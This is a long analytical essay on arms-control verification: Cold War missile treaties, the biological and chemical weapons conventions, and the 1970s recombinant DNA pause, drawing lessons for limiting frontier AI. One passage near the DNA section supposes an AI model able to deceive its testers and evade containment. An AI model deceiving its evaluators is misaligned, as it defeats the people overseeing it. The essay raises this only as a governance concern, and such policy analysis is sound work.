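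In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. Eight years later the two countries agreed to SALT I, which relied on satellites instead of inspectors and limited launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could see only the launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to the arrival of spy satellites.

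Satellites don't fully explain why a freeze was possible in 1972 but not in 1964. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal, so only later improvements in their coverage and detail could have made the difference. The Soviet position had also changed. As Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers. By 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States, so a freeze suited it much better.

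The INF Treaty is a better test, because satellites alone weren't enough to verify it and the two sides had to agree on inspections that both could accept. The United States first called for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see at plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops", because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA suggested no inspections at all.

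The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that produced the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed. The SS-25 looked very similar to the banned SS-20, and their first stages matched. Opening every container would have shown which missile was inside but revealed far too much about the SS-25, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured only the second stage, where the missiles differed. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement permitted, which suggests they watched closely what it collected.

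Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what military secrecy was protecting. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors visiting Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the divisions' weakness and disorganisation. The politicians overruled him. They had concluded that the generals were mostly hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would embarrass the army without helping the United States to win a war. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing more intrusive checks than the Americans wanted, though some of this was probably bluff.

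Coe and Vaynman count this as support for their argument, because a deal followed once both sides judged the trade-off to be mild. But apart from the X-ray scanner, the change was mostly in opinion, since Soviet bases held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. To explain the treaty, one also has to explain why the leaders became less afraid of revealing those secrets.

### Costly signals and new leaders

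One answer is that the two sides came to trust each other, which is how Forsberg (1999) explains the end of the Cold War in *Power, interests and trust*. Kydd (2000) offers a mechanism for how enemies with good reason to suspect each other could begin to build that trust. A government that means to exploit its rival will make promises that carry no risk just as readily as one that wants peace, so such promises prove nothing. A concession is convincing only if making it would harm the exploiter more than it was worth, and it must also be safe enough for the sincere government to risk. In Kydd's model, such concessions exist if trustworthy governments will run greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support.

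Gorbachev's concessions are Kydd's main test, and some gave up a great deal. In December 1988 he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men. By February 1989 he had pulled the army out of Afghanistan, and later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. These acts may well have made START I possible, but they can't explain the INF Treaty, which he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, before any of them. Gorbachev had made real concessions by then. He had halted nuclear tests for a year and a half and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States would, though the second concession was part of the treaty itself.

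Growing trust should also reduce the need for checks, but the record is mixed. START I provided for more kinds of inspection than the INF Treaty, although relations were much warmer by 1991. But when Russia and the United States agreed on further cuts in 2002, they added no new inspections.

Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that people overrate trust, because governments need to believe only that a rival sees some benefit in an agreement, not that it will keep it. They note that the INF Treaty was negotiated during a tense period, when the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements. It had built a large radar in Siberia that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and it was encrypting missile test data that it should have shared under SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never approved. The two countries resolved these complaints only in 1989. Egel and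 Vaynman add that neither agreement collapsed as a result, which is true of the ABM Treaty but less true of SALT II. Reagan abandoned SALT II's limits in 1986, citing Soviet cheating as one reason, but he kept negotiating the INF Treaty.

Vaynman's 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement*, also looks for an explanation in domestic politics. It argues that leadership changes and public unrest make arms control more likely because they make a country's intentions harder to predict, even though uncertainty about a rival is usually an obstacle. A government that is certain its rival is hostile has no reason to take a chance on it. But a new leader might be different, and an agreement with intrusive inspections is a fairly safe way to find out. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* introduces the 2026 book that grew out of this research.

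*Enemies in Agreement* uses data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and finds that both kinds of upheaval are associated with a higher chance of agreement. Its detailed case is again the INF Treaty, where Gorbachev's arrival made American officials less sure of what the Soviet Union wanted. This explanation fits the timing better than Kydd's theory because it requires only that American officials doubted Soviet hostility by 1987, not that they were confident it had ended.

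Upheaval may give governments an opening, but someone has to want to use it. A new leader was clearly not enough. The Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and it walked out of the INF talks under the first of them, Yuri Andropov. It mattered that Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and was willing to overrule his generals.

Vaynman's two theories fit together reasonably well. Politics explains why Soviet leaders reconsidered what they needed to hide, and the trade-off explains why the treaty then provided for an X-ray scanner at a gate instead of free access to the factory. Trust seems to have been more a result of this process than a cause of it.

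### When each side wants to win

These explanations all assume that both sides would gain from a deal, but governments also use arms control to get ahead of their rivals. During the Cold War the United States tended to favour limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, accuses the Soviet Union of doing the same with the ABM Treaty, which restricted a technology in which the Americans were stronger. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, notes that the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to destroy American forces came after the treaty, although US officials had expected it to have the opposite effect.

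Coe and Vaynman reply that ambition alone shouldn't prevent a treaty. If both countries can see which of them would win an arms race, they could sign a treaty that gives that country the same advantage and save the cost of racing. This works only if they agree on who would win. When each expects to pull ahead, no ratio of arms will satisfy both, and inspectors can't settle the disagreement because they can only count what a country has today, not what it will invent. This gap in the theory matters much more for AI than for battleships because AI is so unpredictable.

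Competition for advantage can also stop talks before they begin. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that a government that looks eager for a treaty invites its rival to demand concessions in return. Russian officials may prefer to save arms control as a bargaining chip over Ukraine, and many in the US Congress would oppose any concession made to obtain it. Leaders accept such disadvantages when they fear the alternative. In the Cold War it took the Cuban missile crisis to frighten them enough, and Weisiger sees nothing comparable since.

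Trachtenberg's more basic objection is that the two sides share no goal for a treaty to serve. He argues that the United States wants stability, while Russia and China are arming to overturn the existing order. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. On this view, the United States doesn't need treaties with Britain or France and can't get useful ones with its enemies.

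Trachtenberg argues convincingly that a government won't give up new weapons merely to save money if it expects them to win it something important. But opposed aims don't rule out a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states want exactly opposite things, and a bargain can still leave both better off because conflict is expensive. In 1972 the Soviet Union also wanted to displace the United States, yet it accepted limits on missile defence that lasted thirty years. Trachtenberg's argument about cheating is stronger. Russia developed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the first Trump administration responded by leaving the treaty in 2019.

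### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. President Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. Whatever his real motives, his complaint illustrates the transparency-security trade-off.

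New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Two days after the expiry, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed press reports that American and Russian envoys had informally agreed to stay within the limits for six months while they talked about a new treaty. The understanding included no inspections or agreed definitions, so neither side could be sure what would break it. Lewis and Stein expected that American submarines might soon carry more warheads to sea, and that Russia wouldn't be able to tell. The two sides can still count silos and submarines by satellite, which leaves monitoring roughly where it was in 1972.

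The talks had not begun when the six months ran out in August. A source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making more proposals. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because experts would need a very long time to complete them (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

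On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. Freezing all three arsenals at their current size would keep China far below the other two, while a common cap near the US and Russian levels would allow it to build thousands more warheads.

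Inspections would also be riskier for China. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal where many of them are and still be sure of striking back, while one with a few hundred depends more on its enemies not knowing where to aim.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement before the summit didn't repeat this condition, which was one small sign of movement. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China was willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. That cut would leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China.

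## The biological and chemical weapons conventions compared

A treaty on biological or chemical weapons affects more of a country's civilian economy than a missile treaty needs to, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Governments have nevertheless banned both kinds of weapon completely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, has declarations, routine inspections and short-notice inspections on request.

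Both treaties cover dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications, and they have mostly the same members, but only one has inspectors. Comparing them is therefore about as close as arms control comes to a test of what inspection adds. The test is imperfect because differences between the weapons helped determine which treaty got inspectors.

### Why governments accepted a ban they couldn't check

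In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. A treaty would therefore not require it to give up anything more, and if the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be no worse armed than it had already chosen to be. In terms of the two-country game, the American government thought restraint was its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

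American officials argued that biological weapons had little military value because germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. These doubts were not entirely sincere, since secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that defence planners feared poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that the weapons weren't worth the effort.

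Inspection looked impractical because a weapons laboratory resembles any other microbiology laboratory, and the Soviet Union was still refusing to admit inspectors even to count missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore leaves its members to check compliance. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, explains that a country with evidence of a violation can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, where the accused may have a veto. The ban also depends on purpose, since a member may keep anthrax for vaccine research but not for weapons. An inspector who found some would still have to judge why it was there.

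### The secret Soviet programme

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that made civilian medicines as cover for weapons work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At about this time, biologists were learning to move genes between organisms, and Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that this could produce much better weapons. Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that the convention's lack of verification became an evident weakness almost immediately, as governments recognised this potential. They had agreed to the ban when the weapons seemed to be of little use.

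Mistrust also helped to keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy head who defected in 1992, later said he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no sign of one. If his colleagues believed the same, the Soviet Union was partly competing with an American programme that had ended two decades earlier.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but American scientists disagreed about the evidence for years because none of them could investigate there. Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and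 from President Yeltsin, who admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive work at Sverdlovsk. When researchers were finally able to visit the city, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

British and American teams visited Soviet and then Russian facilities between 1991 and 1994, but their hosts kept them out of key areas, and the three governments had abandoned the visits by 1996. When Russians visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in return, the State Department handled the trip so badly that American drug companies became warier of inspectors.

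### Why the verification protocol failed in 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, allow visits to them, and accept investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told a meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

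Mahley (2001) argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that copying the chemical treaty wouldn't work for biological weapons. Manufacturers make the main ingredients of chemical weapons at a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites. If there were 10,000 sites and inspectors visited 100 at random each year, they would have only about a 10% chance of visiting any given illegal laboratory within ten years.

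An inspection might find nothing. Ward points out that a few kilograms of germs could be enough for a devastating attack, that the equipment might fit in one room, and that a country no longer needs a stockpile because it can grow large amounts from starter cultures within days. Inspections could also expose an honest company's trade secrets. A competitor can learn about the company's market even from a plant's total capacity. Mahley also worried that inspections would expose American research on defence against germs. In Coe and Vaynman's model of inspections, this combination of a small gain in detection and a large loss of secrecy is the worst case.

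Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the talks would have failed even without Mahley's speech. Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities of germs that a country could hold without suspicion, which would have protected a small weapons programme. It also opposed investigations of unusual disease outbreaks, and its delegates were still blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on bad meat. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted to replace national export controls with rules that would have made it much harder to refuse a sale. Ward's account suits the American government, but he supports it with the countries' own working papers, and because the talks needed consensus, any one of these countries could have blocked the protocol.

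The United States was also hiding a biological project. In September 2001, journalists revealed that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless bacteria, but a foreign inspector might have doubted its purpose. Nobody had noticed the plant, which supported Mahley's point about detection.

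Even so, Mahley held the protocol to a higher standard than its American supporters had. According to Ward, the Clinton administration agreed that nobody could fully verify the ban but thought greater openness would deter some violations. That more modest claim may have been right, but governments never tested it.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025) calls the announcement unexpected, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) expresses doubt that it had much substance.

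By the end of August 2026, negotiators in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because no paragraph is binding until everyone accepts the whole report. The United States questioned references to legally binding verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts in recent sessions. An Italian ambassador warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

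The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the group to reach consensus that week so that a conference in 2027 could adopt its recommendations. The recommendations would create one body to review new science and another to organise technical help. On verification, the draft proposes another working group, so adopting it would lead to more talks about inspection but would not establish inspectors.

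CBW Events argues that the Biological Weapons Convention has worked better than its reputation suggests, because biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared. They did spread less than feared, but the treaty can't be the only reason if most armies found the weapons hard to use.

### How chemical inspection works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 members comply with the 1993 convention. Members with chemical weapons must declare them and destroy them while inspectors watch. Eight countries declared stockpiles on joining, totalling 72,304 tonnes. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, but the last country to finish, the United States, did so in July 2023.

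Members also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists, which range from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, to common industrial chemicals such as phosgene. In a normal year inspectors visit about 240 of roughly 5,000 industrial sites. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for equipment or chemicals that don't belong there. Companies may cover up sensitive material, and inspectors can set their chemical analysers to report only substances relevant to the treaty. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory was similarly limited to revealing what was relevant to its treaty.

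If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of violating it, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the inspection can begin 12 hours after notification and that the accused country can't refuse it. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. However, the accused country has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before it must open the site, which gives it time to move some evidence. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser. The United States has also weakened the procedure with a law that lets its president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

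The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that the main American trade association, whose 193 member companies had over 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, had backed a ban for more than a decade. Companies helped write the inspection procedures, which CSIS later cited as an example for drug makers. They also had money at stake, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join.

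GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony by Congress's auditors, found that the first seven American companies to receive inspectors had generally been able to protect their secrets. But nearly a quarter of members failed to submit their declarations in the first years, and the Acronym Institute called the missing declaration from American industry one of the most glaring gaps.

The main American drug makers' association also supported the chemical convention. For the biological protocol, it accepted declarations and challenge investigations but opposed routine visits, which it thought would put too many trade secrets at risk. Biological inspectors would see a drug company's main work, not just the peripheral activities that chemical inspectors would see.

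### Syria and the nerve-agent poisonings

In August 2013 the Syrian government attacked the outskirts of Damascus with sarin, killing more than 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. To avoid American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that his forces kept using prohibited weapons.

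From 2014, the OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete (UN Geneva, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more (Associated Press, 2026). But the inspectors could not search a hostile country by force, and in 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had been naming those responsible for attacks. In 1946, Bernard Baruch had wanted to remove this kind of veto.

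Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in and gave them more than 10,000 documents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW has since confirmed that 42 aerial bombs were destroyed, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. France warned that these finds were only beginning to reveal what Syria had hidden, according to Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. As with the Soviet biological programme, outsiders learned more, but not everything, after the old regime fell. In Syria, though, chemical weapons inspectors had been telling governments for a decade that the country's declaration didn't match what they found.

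Another weakness is that the OPCW's routine inspections are designed to find militarily useful quantities of chemical agents, while an assassin needs far less than a gram. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW identified the poison, and did so again after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, but its routine inspections had no realistic chance of preventing either attack.

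### Two variables that predict what states can limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to try to explain why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely militaries and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing may learn about many others.

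Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, counting some of them twice because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. The best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear materials and chemical weapons. Agreements are possible if states accept close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, and biotechnology since 1953. A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

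The theory helps explain why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972, which better satellites don't fully account for. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By 1971 space rockets were larger and flew from well-known pads, while missiles sat in silos, so analysts could tell them apart. Satellites, by contrast, took on many more uses in the 1970s, and it became hard to distinguish a spacecraft that could repair a satellite from one that could destroy it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

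The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe say it supports their theory because its lack of verification left it badly flawed. Their reading is fair, but their theory is hard to disprove because it counts both missing treaties and weak ones as support.

The table also puts the two conventions in different boxes, although Vaynman and Volpe's description suggests they should share one. They write that chemical and biological weapons both belong to specialised military units, while the related industries reach into much of the economy. Mahley and Ward's explanation of the difference seems better. An army needs tons of chemicals from recognisable plants but only kilograms of germs, which can come from almost anywhere, so chemical weapons are easier to detect even though both technologies count as hard to distinguish.

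### Where AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, with any differences hidden in their code. A government that let inspectors see the code could reveal secrets about the many other systems that use it.

This placement is open to dispute because it depends on what a treaty would limit. Vaynman and Volpe consider a ban on military uses of AI. A pause in building frontier models would apply to civilian and military developers alike, so inspectors would only need to establish whether someone was training such a model, not why. Training one takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are more like a chemical plant than a germ laboratory.

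A data centre that trains new models can also run existing ones for hospitals, banks or an army, so inspectors would have to look at what the chips were doing, and they might learn other things in the process. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their data because a chip is only a component of a weapon. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would have been hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits any of them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. Governments that feared losing control of AI would have much more to gain, and Wasil and colleagues expect countries to accept more openness as they perceive more danger.

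If researchers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, inspectors will face something closer to Mahley's problem with biology. A limit on chips would then need regular revision. The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for such revision when genetic engineering changed what its members could do.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, much as the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Countries can often detect an attack even when they can't find the laboratory behind it. But, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, other countries can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but responding afterwards offers little protection against an AI system that nobody can stop.

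## The 1974-75 pause in recombinant DNA research

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. As far as anyone knows, scientists stopped for seven months. The pause is the clearest case of people halting work on a technology because they didn't know the risk.

Neither the pause nor the Biological Weapons Convention had inspectors. The convention, which came into force a month after the pause ended, fared much worse than the pause. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that states negotiated the convention, while individual scientists organised the conference that decided how research should resume.

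### Tumour virus genes in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1972 researchers in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join, whatever species they come from. To copy the spliced DNA, a biologist can insert it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to each other. The bacterium then copies the plasmid as it multiplies. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut.

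In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who worked on such viruses in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned to object. Berg put the experiment off, and later wrote that several scientists had feared bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer.

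SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and by 1973 the records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. But these people had received the virus itself, not gut bacteria that carried its genes and might spread them. Biologists also worried about creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or produced toxins.

Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists could only learn whether such a bacterium was dangerous by doing the experiments that seemed too risky. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during much of the controversy. He adds that many of the scientists involved had little training in handling germs. Some still sucked up cultures by mouth through a tube, with only a cotton plug for protection.

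### The letter and the conference

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting that he and Stanley Cohen had joined plasmids carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues then published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually called the Berg letter. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for certain kinds of antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. It also called for an international conference early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

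About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Others objected when colleagues proposed rules for their experiments. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports Berg's observation that scientists saw risks in other people's work but not in their own.

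Two things helped the scientists agree. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, promoted using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which gave researchers a way to resume work. The lawyers then described what an accident could cost the scientists in court. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled a warning that less sympathetic people would take the lead if the scientists didn't (Michigan Public, 2025). The organisers spent the last night writing a statement, and only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it the next day.

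*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the conference's rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
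| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No sucking up liquids by mouth, cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Adding genes that could make an already dangerous germ much worse | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
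| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs | No experiments |

These categories were guesses, and the statement described them as interim. The conference wanted precautions to be strict at first and to change as knowledge improved. In 1976 the NIH turned the principles into detailed guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH required some experiments to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

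In 1977, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. NIH researchers led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also ran an experiment of the kind deferred under the 1974 letter. Working under maximum containment, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH eased its rules in January 1979. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and that nobody had documented any harm to public health after millions of them.

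The arrangement made the strictness of the limits depend on later evidence, like the conditional treaty suggested by economists' models of learning. It worked for DNA because biologists could study the danger on a small scale, in sealed rooms, with organisms unlikely to survive outside. Small AI models are a less reliable guide to larger ones, and a model capable of deceiving its testers would be harder to contain than a weakened bacterium.

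### Why the pause held without inspectors

Berg and Singer say the pause was "universally observed". They helped to organise it, and nobody inspected any laboratories, so their statement is good evidence that no breach came to light but weaker evidence that none occurred. Biologists weren't unusually good at keeping promises. In the early 1970s the NIH had begun requiring researchers to sign an agreement on precautions before it would share some potentially hazardous viruses with them, and Fredrickson reports that a number of those who signed failed to honour it.

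Scientists had little reason to cheat during the pause. Only a small community could do the experiments, and its leading members had signed the letter, including Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from pressing ahead. Cohen had at first threatened to write his own letter because he feared that Berg's committee, which had no plasmid experts, would unfairly restrict his field.

Biologists also had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach. This made verification almost automatic, which it would not be for a military laboratory or a private company.

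Public funders gave the pause some force. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. France went further in the summer of 1974, when its research funding agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews, so the pause was not entirely voluntary, at least for French scientists.

Researchers gave up little by waiting, because the letter covered only some experiments and included a promise of a conference within months, and nobody yet had a product to sell. In terms of the two-country game, racing alone offered a few months' lead on a scientific paper and risked an epidemic that might begin with the researcher's own staff. Even a slight suspicion of danger therefore made restraint worthwhile.

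Compliance became less certain as the commercial and scientific rewards grew. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies. In 1977 the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that researchers at Boyer's university, competing with other teams to copy the rat insulin gene, had used a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the material, but the public did not learn of the breach for months.

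### What the organisers left out

The conference discussed laboratory accidents and largely ignored what people might do with the technology on purpose. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who argues that the reason was political. In her account, the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

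Berg and Singer say they deliberately left out ethics because there was too little time and the applications were still speculative. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) adds that the organisers had to address health hazards because scientists were already planning the experiments. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days. A meeting that also had to settle the ethics of altering human genes might not have reached any agreement.

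The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. The Soviet delegates told the conference that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), they were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. An agreement among scientists could not bind that programme, and outsiders could not have known whether it observed the pause.

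Cobb writes that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If this had come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves might have looked like a plan to get rich.

Critics also objected to who was making the decisions. The group Science for the People wrote to the conference that molecular biologists couldn't wisely regulate the field alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Later, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on experiments at its universities, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

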